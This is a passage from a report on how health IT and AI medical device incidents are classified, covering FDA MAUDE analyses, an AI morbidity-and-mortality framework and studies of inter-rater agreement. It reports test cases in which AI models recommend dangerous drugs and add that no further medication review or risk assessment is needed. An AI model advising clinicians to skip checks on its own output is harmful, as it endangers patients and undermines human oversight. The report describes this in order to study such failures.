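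The breadth of the eight dimensions is more useful as a reminder of where to look. Castro and colleagues found that health IT was usually a hidden weakness rather than the direct cause of harm, so people at the scene could easily miss it. The Joint Commission therefore advises hospitals to investigate all eight dimensions, even when technology does not at first seem involved.

### Coding the methotrexate case

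The table shows how a coder might sort the facts of the constructed case under each scheme. Neither scheme provides an official answer, but the right-hand column follows Castro and colleagues' practice where they describe a similar factor.

| Fact | Australian Commission's list | Eight dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| The old clinic's record says "daily" | Use: wrong entry, at another organisation | Clinical content, or human-computer interface if somebody mistyped it |
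| The assistant repeats "daily" without a query | Problem with the system: wrong output, if the coder considers the draft wrong | Hardware and software, or clinical content |
| The screen does not show the source | Problem with the system: usability | Human-computer interface |
| The product does not check the frequency | Problem with the system: local configuration or missing function | Clinical content |
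| The clinician signs without opening the chart | Use: wrong entry, perhaps with cognitive load | Human-computer interface, or people |
| No pharmacist reviews refills | No clear category | Workflow and communication, or internal policies |

The schemes differ most over the signature, which would count as an interface problem in one database and a use problem in the other. Castro and colleagues describe events in which the software filled in an order with the wrong dose or frequency and nobody corrected it. They counted these events under the human-computer interface. This case is similar, but with an AI assistant instead of an ordinary order form. In the Australian list, the signature fits most obviously under "Use error; wrong entry/retrieval".

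The schemes nearly agree about the missing frequency check, which both treat as a gap in the technology. Such gaps may be common. *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate*, a survey of pharmacies, reports that pharmacies had not widely adopted the recommended safety measures. It recommends prioritizing strong IT-based barriers against daily dosing.

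The absent pharmacist has no clear place in the Australian list. The closest category is "fit with workflow", but the Commission's example is a nurse who can't open the medication chart at the bedside, which is a fault in how the software suits the work. The clinic's refills would have lacked a second check whatever software it used. The list classifies problems with IT, though, and Magrabi and colleagues analysed contributing factors separately in 2010. A hospital that adopted only the list would need to add that analysis.

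Both schemes have trouble classifying the model's errors. The Commission's examples of wrong output include a printed prescription that did not match the medicines on the screen. The system held the right information but reproduced it incorrectly. The assistant's draft matched the record exactly, but the record was wrong. Whether the draft counts as wrong output depends on whether the assistant was supposed to copy the record or question it, and neither scheme specifies which. Using the eight dimensions, a coder would probably put the model's failure to notice a well-known hazard under hardware and software, the same category as a server crash.

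If the clinic's form allowed only one code, the clinic would most likely choose "use error", because the signing log is the record most likely to survive. An honest answer could still leave out the screen, the missing check and the pharmacist.

### Whether better categories would help

Jabin (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, argues that such trouble is unavoidable in any scheme. In his example, a doctor enters a medication order twice because the screen design and workflow pressures allow it, and somebody notices the duplicate before it does any harm. Depending on the scheme, a coder could file this under medication, workflow, software design or user error.

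He sees four problems with classification. One is that it breaks an interaction into separate parts, so a record lists a screen problem and a user problem but omits how one led to the other. Another is that it reduces a process to a moment, so the coder records when somebody noticed the duplicate order but not the months in which staff adapted to an awkward screen. The VA's diuretic case shows both problems, since none of its four labels indicates that staff had learned from false alarms to ignore a warning.

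Jabin's third concern is scale. If the same faulty screen produces duplicate orders on several wards, a database may count them as unrelated incidents. This matters a great deal for AI assistants because a vendor can change the standing instructions for every customer at once. Twenty clinics might each report a careless signature in the same month after a single update removed the source from the display.

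The fourth is that people start to treat "use error" as an explanation. Safety specialists adopted the term to avoid blaming users, but Jabin argues that using it as a category can still lead to blame, even if the category doesn't mention it. Coders find it easier to identify what a person did than how the design encouraged it, and once they have coded enough incidents this way, the organisation sees a problem with its staff.

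He thinks more detailed categories won't solve the problem because they only move the boundaries. Language models that sort incident reports won't solve it either. They may make the sorting faster and more consistent, but they still reduce a complicated story to a few labels, and could repeat the same simplifications on a larger scale.

Jabin presents no new data, and his general claim is hard to dispute, since any summary leaves something out. In practice, an omission matters if the missing information would have changed the repair. Some losses look easier to reduce than others. A database that recorded the product version with each incident could link the twenty clinics, and a coder could add a sentence on how one factor led to another. Jabin accepts that linked events and structured narratives improve the record but maintains that the underlying limits remain.

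He still calls classification "indispensable" for surveillance, learning and governance, but recommends combining it with methods that keep the context, such as interviews, narratives and tracing a process step by step. *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* describes one such combination, in which researchers apply existing categories, follow the clinical workflow and look for themes the categories miss.

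A clinic that sees one methotrexate overdose can't tell whether the cause was a rare lapse or a fault in the product. A regulator that receives fifty similar reports might be able to, but only if it can find them, which is difficult if half the clinics filed them under "use error" and the other half under "usability".

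## Schemes adapted to AI systems

The FDA tracks the safety of medical AI on the market mainly through MAUDE, its database of device incidents. In 2023, a team that included Magrabi published the first systematic analysis of MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning. The reports date from January 2015 to October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the devices did narrow jobs such as enhancing a scan or classifying a heartbeat. The figures describe an earlier period of medical AI, but later researchers have had the same difficulties attributing failures.

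### The first analysis

The FDA did not record which devices used machine learning, so the team compiled a list of 508 candidate devices from earlier publications and searched MAUDE for them. They then checked approval documents and marketing material to confirm that the devices in the reports used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices.

The team started with Magrabi's health IT categories and added three for AI devices: algorithm errors, in which the device produced a wrong result from its input; errors in carrying out a task with the device; and contraindicated use, meaning use against the manufacturer's stated indications. They first decided whether each event was mainly a device problem or a use problem. They then gave it a single category, based on the root cause the reporter had identified or the factor that contributed most to the event. Finally, they sorted the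 problems by where they arose.

| Where the problem arose | Share of 266 events | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching the device | 82% | A scanner stopped mid-procedure, or part of an image was cut off |
| Processing inside the device | 11% | A monitor miscalculated a heart rate |
| The device's output | Under 1% | The screen froze while a user viewed images |
| The user's input | 4% | A user chose the wrong settings or positioned a patient badly |
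| The purpose or manner of use | 3% | A patient relied on a rhythm monitor to rule out a heart attack |

Device problems made up 93% of events and use problems 7%. Algorithm errors accounted for only 25 events. However, 10 of the 18 use problems involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems, a relative risk of 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The team concluded that safety work should address the whole system rather than just algorithms, especially how people interact with the devices.

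### What the percentages can bear

One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 events. Most reports about missing data concerned this machine, and they typically described mechanical faults, such as a scanner arm that moved without a command. The team counted these faults under data input because the machine had failed to capture an image. In 203 of the data input events, the device captured no data. Only the other 15 involved data with errors, although the name "data input" suggests bad data misleading an algorithm.

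Without the mammography machine, 82 events remain. If all 184 of its reports concerned data input, removing them would reduce that category from 82% to 41% of events and raise algorithm errors from 9% to 30%. Neither set of figures shows how often AI devices fail in each way, because MAUDE does not record how often anyone uses them. The figures also change so much when one product is removed that they are weak evidence about AI devices in general.

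The split between device and use problems has a different weakness, because the team relied on the cause that the reporter gave, and manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports. In five events, people having a heart attack used a home heart monitor and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". The device detects irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks, as its labelling states, so the manufacturer called these events use errors. The team filed them under contraindicated use, and they make up more than a quarter of all the use problems. But somebody with chest pain who reads the word "normal" may well think that nothing is wrong, and one of the five reported delaying emergency care because of the result. A result this easy to misread is an interface factor, even if the labelling is correct.

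In another event, a radiotherapy planner working from home during the pandemic used a laptop with a small screen and accidentally clicked a function that moved the treatment target. A later review missed the change, and the patient received radiation in the wrong place. The team attributed the event to the user's input. An investigator who could record several factors would also list the small screen, the failed review and a function that was too easy to trigger.

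The reporting rules may have produced part of the finding about harm, which is the finding most likely to influence policy. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The rule doesn't cover a harmless mistake by the user of a working device. MAUDE therefore contains many reports of harmless malfunctions and probably few of harmless use errors, which makes use errors look more dangerous than they are.

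If MAUDE missed just 57 harmless use problems, the true rate of harm would be 13% in both groups. Unreported harmless malfunctions would instead widen the difference, so these data can't establish its true size. The count also combines very different harms. More than half of the 43 harmful events involved extra exposure to X-rays, often because staff had to repeat a scan, while two involved deaths.

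The analysis shows that AI devices can hurt people even when the algorithm works as its designers intended, but it cannot be used to rank the causes.

### Later studies of the same database

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices on the FDA's list of AI products. A few products again accounted for most of the reports, but they were different ones. A system that identifies microbes was the subject of 319 reports, and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app was the subject of 275. The 2023 team had excluded blood glucose meters because it found no sign of machine learning in their approval documents. The two studies used different definitions of an AI device, and that choice largely determined which failures looked typical.

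Reporters classed 91% of the 943 events as malfunctions. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives a similar proportion, 458 of 489 events. These figures are weaker evidence against the technology than they appear, because MAUDE's main field for the type of event offers only malfunction, injury or death. A reporter who wants to record a user's mistake has to put it in the narrative.

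Babic and colleagues read the narratives and found that many events labelled "malfunctions" were mistakes by users, technicians or analysts. One person had used an expired cartridge of test strips with the glucose monitor, and another accepted that the error was their own. Both recorded deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither death was attributed to the device in the reports. The study gives no count of the mislabelled events, so it cannot be used to correct the 91%.

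One of its examples is harder to classify than the mislabelled test strips. In 2019 a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a new scan showed that the first result had been wrong. HeartFlow's investigation attributed the error to an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues conclude that "injury" was the wrong label, because the device had not caused the harm. That conclusion depends on whether the analyst counts as part of the device. If the analyst worked for the manufacturer, the mistake was part of the service the hospital had bought, and the hospital could have done little to prevent it. If the analyst worked for the hospital, better training there might have helped.

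The reports also lack much of the workflow information an investigator would need. None of the 943 included the location of the event, although this field is usually empty for other devices too. In 73%, nobody had recorded whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Without these facts, an investigator often can't tell whether a trained technician or a patient at home was using the device.

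MAUDE collects reports one event at a time, so it misses some model failures that only become visible across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily made a mistake, since it also implied a 20% chance of that outcome. But if the device gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high.

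A more detailed list of codes solves only part of the problem. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied the codes of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum to 903 devices, using MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. At the level they used, the list has 27 categories, including separate ones for usage, output and the interface between human and device, but none for the model. A single software code covers both conventional programs and AI systems, so a badly trained model and an ordinary bug in the surrounding product receive the same label.

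Ren and colleagues also looked at which problems were associated with recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, and 9 of the 18 with a report coded as "insufficient information". After adjustment for other characteristics, each code was associated with roughly three times the rate of recall, but the 95% intervals were very wide, from slightly below no effect to more than tenfold. The study compared whole devices, so a manufacturer may have recalled a device for a reason other than its reported usage problem. The association is a reason for regulators to follow up vague reports, but it does not identify what went wrong.

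Newer reports have not made the role of AI much clearer. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have had nothing to do with AI, or their writers may not have recognised its role.

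In at least 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors allegedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other incidents to how data was displayed, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. The company thus attributed similar complaints to the model, the interface and the way people used the product. These attributions may be right, but outsiders can't check them because Medtronic declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

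### AI Morbidity and Mortality

Hospitals have an older way to learn from individual cases. At a morbidity and mortality conference, surgeons and their colleagues reconstruct what happened to a patient and decide what to change. Mui and colleagues adapt this practice to AI in their framework, which classifies each event along four axes:

- the *trigger*, the condition that exposed a weakness
- the *mechanism*, the process by which the AI system or the workflow around it created a risk
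- the *clinical pathway*, the way the event affected care or could have affected it
- the *corrective action*, the repair that the reviewers assign

One of their test cases concerns a 72-year-old with a urinary infection who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. The trigger was the choice of an antibiotic for an older patient on warfarin, and the mechanism was a failure to recognise the interaction. The clinical pathway was an unsuitable recommendation that increased the risk of bleeding. The corrective actions included a fixed software check for such interactions and a pharmacist's review of high-risk combinations.

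The order of the axes can preserve how one factor led to another, which the health IT schemes do not preserve. In the VA's diuretic case, reviewers could have entered the earlier false alarms as the trigger and the pharmacist's override as part of the mechanism. But they would also have had to put the pharmacist's wrong entry and the nurse's ignorance of it in the mechanism field.

In Mui and colleagues' "tool-in-loop attribution", reviewers trace where a risk entered and how it spread, from the patient's circumstances through the AI's input and output to the display, the user's interpretation and the action taken. They do not have to choose between the tool and the clinician, or name a main cause. This should lead to fuller reviews, but a hospital that wanted separate totals for the model, the interface and the workflow would have to code its cases again, because a mechanism can lie in any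 of the three.

The form for frontline clinicians has a field for the "expected safe output", which makes reviewers' standard for the AI explicit. In the methotrexate vignette, the expected output would have identified daily dosing as a high-risk error and recommended verification before any refill. A vendor could dispute that entry, but the disagreement would at least be visible. The form has no matching field for what the screen or the clinician should have done.

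Investigators add technical details to the clinicians' account, along with any difference between the system's approved and actual use. A review can go ahead without the technical details, but reviewers then note the gap as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness the institution should fix. For example, a hospital that could not obtain its assistant's logs might make access to them a condition of its next contract.

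The framework also covers clinicians who use consumer chatbots that their hospital has not approved. Mui and colleagues treat such cases as failures of governance and workflow, whatever the chatbot wrote, because nobody had validated or monitored the tool for that purpose. The framework does not cover patients who consult chatbots on their own.

Two clinicians, Mui and Sanjay Basu, tried out the scheme by applying its four axes to five cases, and they agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence of reliability. The raters were not independent of the scheme, since they both worked on the framework. They wrote a phrase or several sentences for each axis instead of choosing from a fixed list, and the paper doesn't show their separate answers or explain what counted as a match. The 20 agreements also come from only five cases, so they are not 20 independent tests.

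More importantly, the cases were easy because each consisted only of a short clinical summary and a model's flawed answer to it. No clinician received the answer through a product or acted on it. All five mechanisms therefore describe mistakes in the answer, such as an overlooked interaction or a missing dose calculation. The raters never had to divide responsibility for an event among several parts of a system, which is what the framework is meant to help with. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the framework's reliability still needs testing across reviewers, institutions and AI tools.

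### What generative assistants add

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invited comments and proposed no policy. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency thinks these devices may be distinct because they can accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks, respond differently to similar prompts, and change when someone updates the underlying model. These features make some of the older categories difficult to apply.

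The 2023 team could apply the category of contraindicated use, for example, to the home heart monitor because its labelling excluded heart attacks. An assistant that accepts any typed request may have no such clear boundary. If a clinician types "sort out her repeat prescriptions", the request may or may not include checking whether the old doses were safe. A coder would need to know exactly what the clinician typed, what the vendor had promised and what the hospital had approved.

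The wording of an answer also matters more with an assistant than with a heart monitor, because a monitor returns a reading or a short label, while an assistant can give advice about whether to check its work. In the warfarin case, the model's answer ended with "No additional medication review required." In another of Mui and colleagues' cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended renewing an oestrogen-containing contraceptive for a woman with a previous blood clot, and added that she needed no further risk assessment at that visit. If a clinician followed either answer and skipped the check, a coder using the 2023 scheme could reasonably record a use problem. That label would omit the assistant's advice against checking. These cases can't show how often clinicians follow such advice, but they show that a coder needs the full wording of the answer as well as the recommended drug.

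People can influence the assistant in the same way. Mui and colleagues give a triage example in which a bystander's reassurance leads an AI system to underestimate an emergency. The model's error lies in giving the bystander's words too much weight. Calling this a data-input problem because the words are part of the input would put it in the same category as a broken scanner, even though the input may accurately record what the bystander said.

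Conversation history makes it harder to tell a bad input from a bad output. Suppose the clinician in the methotrexate case first asks the assistant to summarize the old records, which state no frequency, and it wrongly writes "daily". When the clinician later asks it to draft the refills, it copies the dose from its own summary. A coder who sees only the second exchange will find a faithful answer to a faulty input and miss that the model introduced the error in the first exchange. Any scheme that assigns an event to one stage has to specify how far back the coder should look.

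The older schemes assume that a person stands between the output and the patient, which may not be true of assistants that act through other software. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a scale in the FDA's paper that runs from information that directs no action, through output that directs someone's action, to action under a clinician's supervision and finally full autonomy. A second scale measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. If an assistant drafts a methotrexate refill for signature, the investigator can examine a person's decision to sign it. If the assistant sends the refill straight to the pharmacy, there is no signature to classify as a use error. The investigator must then ask who allowed it to send prescriptions and what the pharmacy's software returned, which requires the records of tools and permissions that Ezell and colleagues recommend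 keeping.

Supervised action may be the hardest level to classify, because a coder can almost always say that the supervisor should have caught the error. Medical groups have an interest in resisting that conclusion. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Even if the FDA agreed, an investigator would need to record whether the clinician had the time and information to supervise properly.

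Lenz reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring options include repeating standard tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for declining performance. These could reveal failures that appear only across many patients, as with the device that gave everyone an 80% chance of disease. A review of only the assistant's output would still not show whether its users had opened the chart before signing.

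## Whether investigators agree with one another

The totals in an incident database depend on how consistently people classify the reports. Researchers test this by having two or more people classify the same incidents independently. How closely their answers match is called inter-rater reliability.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure is the share of incidents on which two raters agree, but it can mislead. Two people who each marked 90% of incidents "use" and 10% "system", at random and without reading them, would still agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

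κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, and pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater used each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.6 count as "substantial", but whether that is good enough depends on what people will do with the labels.

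The Mayo Clinic study of medication software for children, *Development of a Taxonomy for Medication-Related Patient Safety Events*, gives both raw agreement and kappa. Its two reviewers agreed on 87.8% of the safety reports that hospital staff had filed, with a kappa of 0.688. On help-desk tickets they agreed on 73.6%, with a kappa of 0.556. Rearranging the formula to pe = (po − κ) / (1 − κ) gives the chance agreement:

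- Staff reports: (0.878 − 0.688) / (1 − 0.688) ≈ 0.61
- Help-desk tickets: (0.736 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) ≈ 0.41

Chance alone would have produced 61% agreement on the staff reports. The reviewers agreed on 87.8%, which is 27 percentage points above chance out of a possible 39. On the tickets, they were 33 points above chance out of a possible 60 or so. Chance agreement can reach 61% only if both reviewers put at least 61% of the reports in the same category, so the 87.8% is due in large part to one very common answer.

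### What can distort a kappa

When one category is rare, kappa can be very low even though raters hardly disagree. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had a committee at a hospital in Maastricht re-examine the records of 50 patients who had died. In 22 cases, the committee twice considered whether the same adverse event, meaning harm from care rather than from illness, might have contributed to the death. It gave the same answer in 21 of them, or 95%. But it had said "yes" 21 times in the first round and 22 times in the second, so the agreement expected by chance was also 95%, and kappa was exactly 0. This happened because the sample contained almost no cases in which the answer could have been "no", not because the committee was guessing.

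The same thing could happen with AI incidents if raters rarely had reason to blame the model. They would agree on nearly every case, and a single disagreement could change kappa substantially.

Allowing several labels per incident causes a different problem, because raw agreement counts the labels that both raters left blank. Suppose a scheme has 32 labels, and two raters each give an incident two of them, with one in common. They agree about 30 of the 32 labels (94%), mainly because they both left 29 blank. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared labels by the number that either rater used, is only 33%. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, reports a Jaccard index of 0.66 and a pooled kappa of 0.76 for two annotators using a scheme with 32 subcategories. Both figures describe the same annotations, but the Jaccard index ignores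 labels that neither annotator used. Some researchers avoid the issue by comparing only each rater's main label, which forces raters to choose one main cause when there are several.

The number of categories also affects kappa. If two raters agree on 80% of incidents, kappa is 0.6 with two equally common categories and 0.78 with ten, because chance agreement is lower with ten. But finer categories are harder to tell apart, so raw agreement tends to fall. Ranking schemes of very different sizes by kappa alone therefore makes little sense.

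Calibration usually raises agreement. Raters classify a practice set, discuss their differences and rewrite unclear definitions before the real test. This is sensible for a team that will code thousands of incidents, but the resulting kappa doesn't measure how well people who had only read the manual would agree.

Palojoki and colleagues reached 97.7% agreement on their Finnish scheme after seven rounds of classification, but did not report kappa. That figure leaves out 74 of the 501 reports, most of which contained too little information to classify reliably. If the raters had disagreed about all 74, agreement would have been 83%. Agreement for the whole set probably lies between these two figures, but a hospital would want help with the hard cases in particular.

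### The Mayo Clinic's two kinds of record

Before the reviewers at the Mayo Clinic measured their agreement, one of them tried four existing classification schemes on 80 staff reports and 140 help-desk tickets. An event counted as classifiable only if the reviewer could place it in a category confidently and without ambiguity.

| Scheme | Staff reports classifiable | Tickets classifiable |
|---|---|---|
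| Three broad "safety domains" | 86% | 99% |
| Sittig and Singh's eight dimensions | 86% | 100% |
| Magrabi's list | 61% | 99% |
| Five "safety concerns" from Sittig and colleagues, merged with the clinic's own categories | 36% | 100% |

Tickets did better under every scheme. Help-desk staff had investigated the problems and added notes on the cause and the solution, while staff reports often contained only what the reporter had noticed. For example, a nurse who writes "wrong dose displayed" may have no way to know what caused the error.

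A high score in the table does not necessarily make a scheme more useful. Under the safety domains, 92% of the tickets fell under one principle, "complete/correct use of HIT", from which a safety officer would learn very little. The hospital's patient safety subcommittee chose the merged scheme, although it fitted the fewest staff reports, only 38% even after revision. Its members wanted categories for why events happened, and thought Magrabi's list dealt mostly with what had happened. They also wanted a short list that would work as a flowchart. Their choice seems reasonable, since a category for causes should stay empty when nobody has recorded the cause.

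The reviewers then calibrated on a quarter of a new set of events and classified the rest separately. After calibrating, they still disagreed on 29 of 212 tickets about whether the cause was "setup incorrect" or "faulty process/design choices". They agreed on 73.6% of the tickets overall, so this distinction accounted for about half of their 56 disagreements. If they had agreed on those 29 tickets, their raw agreement would have been 87%, almost the same as for the staff reports.

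They had a clear rule for distinguishing incorrect setups from faulty design choices. A setup was incorrect if the software did not do what its designers had intended, and a design choice was faulty if the software did what the designers had intended but users needed something else. For example, one system rounded newborns' doses to the nearest 0.1 mL instead of 0.01 mL. They treated this as an incorrect setup, a slip by whoever configured the system. But if the designers had deliberately specified 0.1 mL, the same setting would have been a faulty design choice, even though the screen, the dose and the danger to the child would be identical.

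To apply the rule, a reviewer has to know what somebody decided months or years earlier. The tickets often did not include this, so the reviewers had to infer it, and they reached different answers. They concluded that the problem was the available information, not the scheme. That is fair, but the distinction will stay unreliable in practice until somebody documents the intentions it depends on.

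The same distinction applies to AI products. If the methotrexate assistant had no working frequency check, its vendor may have decided that clinicians already saw too many alerts, or may have forgotten to switch the check on. The vendor would need to rethink its policy in the first case and correct a setting in the second. A dated specification would show which happened, but only the vendor is likely to have one.

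### Finding causes before naming them

In many reliability tests, raters label a finished description. An investigator must first decide which facts count as causes, and people agree less about that.

In *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals* (2009), the Dutch researchers Smits, Janssen and colleagues tested whether analysts using a method called PRISMA agree on the root causes of an event and on how to classify them. The analyst starts with the event and asks "why" repeatedly, building a tree of causes, and treats those at the bottom as root causes. The analyst then assigns each root cause to a main category, such as technical, organisational or human, and to one of 20 subcategories. The researchers took 300 reports that experienced analysts had already worked through and had them analysed again. They used half of the reports to compare the number and description of root causes, and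 the other half to compare their classification.

*The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* (Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues, 2009), a later paper by the same group, reports a kappa of 0.45 for the number of root causes, 0.70 for the main category and 0.63 for the subcategory. The first two figures are 0.46 and 0.71 in the original abstract. When the researchers compared the descriptions of root causes, 54% agreed, 17% partly agreed and 29% did not.

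Analysts agreed fairly well on what to call a cause, but less well on how many causes there were. The researchers concluded that the method is reliable, though a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality calls the agreement on the number and type of root causes "only moderate". The method may be reliable enough for a hospital that only counts labels, but a hospital that wants to know what to repair has a problem if a second analyst would have found a cause that the first one missed.

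Most disagreements over classification concerned external causes, meaning those outside the control of the organisation doing the analysis. In the emergency departments, 46% of root causes were external. The researchers counted an external human cause when a laboratory worker forgot to enter a result, and an external organisational cause when a worker saved up blood samples until the testing machine was full. To tell such cases apart, an analyst needs to know whether the worker was following a local practice, but the researchers had interviewed no staff outside the emergency departments. A clinic that investigates an AI assistant faces much the same difficulty, because the model and most of the interface belong to other firms.

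Accident research outside medicine has produced similar results. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the causes of accidents into levels that run from unsafe acts up to organisational influences. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), 125 safety professionals classified 95 causal factors that the researchers had already extracted from accident reports, and their classifications were reliable. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell) reviewed 14 papers and found acceptable reliability in most. Two of the reviewers, Wiegmann and Shappell, had developed HFACS themselves.

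Raters agree less when they start from an account of an accident. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, asked 123 American naval aviators training as safety officers to analyse one of two real accidents, choosing from 147 detailed codes in the US military's version of HFACS. Seven codes for one accident and ten for the other were each chosen by at least half of the aviators who analysed it, but none reached O'Connor's threshold of 0.6 on an index where 1 is total agreement. The threshold was demanding, requiring about 89% of the aviators to give the same answer. Aviators agreed more often about which codes did not apply. Among the codes that most of them rejected, 72% met the threshold for the first accident and 88% for the second.

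The aviators agreed about what had not caused the accidents. They had little difficulty ruling out the weather or a medical condition, but much more deciding whether "checklist error" applied, which 71% of them chose for one accident. Two experts identified 21 codes for that accident, and the aviators matched them more often than chance would predict on only six. Averages can conceal this pattern. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips's *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* reports a mean kappa of 0.75 among 22 military officers, along with high agreement on the factors that did not contribute.

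Inexperience does not explain every disagreement. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* found low agreement on categories among both military air traffic controllers and human factors specialists. One reason suggested for conflicting results, in the correspondence that followed the review of 14 papers (under Burnham's letter to the editor, 2017), is that some tests made coders identify causes before classifying them. This makes those tests harder but also more like real investigations.

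### Agreeing on how causes connect

Some methods are designed to preserve the connections between factors that a list of labels loses. In an AcciMap, the analyst arranges the contributing factors in levels, from equipment up to government, and draws links between them. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control, such as a missing instruction or a lack of feedback, and CAST is the procedure for analysing accidents with STAMP.

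*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) applied both methods to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian. Thirty safety practitioners received training and then analysed the crash twice, four weeks apart. The researchers supplied the contributing factors, so participants did not have to identify them. The table gives hit rates, the share of one analysis that also appeared in another. The comparisons between people use ten experienced participants.

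| Task | Different analysts | Same analyst, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: place each factor on a level | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| AcciMap: draw links between factors | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| STAMP-CAST: assign each factor to a control or feedback mechanism | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| STAMP-CAST: classify the failure | 0.56 | 0.43 |

All of these scores are below the 0.8 that the researchers considered acceptable. Scores were lowest for the links in the AcciMaps, and analysts reproduced little more than a third of their own links. Participants had only an hour for each analysis and most had little experience with the methods, so a professional team might do better. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix the weaknesses of classification by recording how one factor led to another, because people agree less on these links than on the less informative labels.

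The same paper describes an earlier test in which three teams used AcciMap on a healthcare incident. They drew 15, 31 and 21 links, and they identified factors close to the physical events more consistently than organisational ones. If that holds generally, workflow factors would be the easiest to leave out when investigating an AI incident. Two investigators might agree that a clinician signed a bad draft but disagree about whether the clinic's staffing contributed to it.

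Agreement drops further when analysts also choose the factors. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two that used STAMP shared 65% of their causal factors, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38%. The overlap between the two methods was 8%. With only two studies for each method, the difference between 65% and 38% may reflect the particular analysts. The 8% is harder to dismiss, although analysts will also seem to disagree if they divide the same events into larger or smaller factors. In a doctoral thesis on AcciMap, Branford found that every participant's result differed from the experts' and from every other participant's. Some differences did not matter, and clearer procedures could have removed others, but some came from judgements that no procedure could eliminate.

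### Agreement after discussion

Reviewers who disagree often discuss the case, and their agreement then rises. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* (Okoniewska, Santana and colleagues, 2016), three Canadian doctors worked in pairs on 369 cases in which patients had reported a problem after leaving hospital. For each case they decided whether medical care or the underlying illness was the more likely cause. The three pairs had kappas of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.14 in the first round, and 0.62, 0.76 and 0.67 after re-rating the cases.

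Only the first set measures independent judgement. The second kappa would rise whether one doctor had pointed out a test result that the other had overlooked, which would be a real improvement, or had simply been more persistent.

A better test is whether a different pair of reviewers would reach the same conclusion. Klein and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and others in which discussion barely changed overall reliability, raising kappa from 0.36 to 0.40. In *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessment of adverse events*, Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2008) drew on a Dutch study in which pairs of doctors reviewed 4,272 records, and concluded that having two reviewers does not improve agreement. Two reviewers can settle their differences through discussion and still be no more likely to agree with another pair.

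The Maastricht committee discussed every case as a group, which should have reduced the effect of individual opinions. Between its two rounds, kappa was 0.64 for whether an adverse event had occurred but only 0.32 for whether anyone could have prevented it. Judging preventability is closer to attribution, because it requires deciding what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

The committee's answer also seemed to depend on which doctor had studied the record and presented it. Kappa for preventability was 0.64 when the same doctor did so both times and 0.03 when a different doctor did so the second time. Each subgroup had only about a dozen cases, and one of the published figures must be wrong, because the paper gives 57% raw agreement for the same-doctor cases and kappa can't be higher than raw agreement. The other counts imply that the committee agreed on ten of those 12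 cases, or 83%. Still, a gap this large suggests that a committee's finding may depend heavily on who prepares the file. Klein and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition of preventability.

For root causes, the committee could compare only nine cases. It agreed on seven, for a kappa of 0.5 with a confidence interval from 0 to 1.

### When coders agree and the label is still wrong

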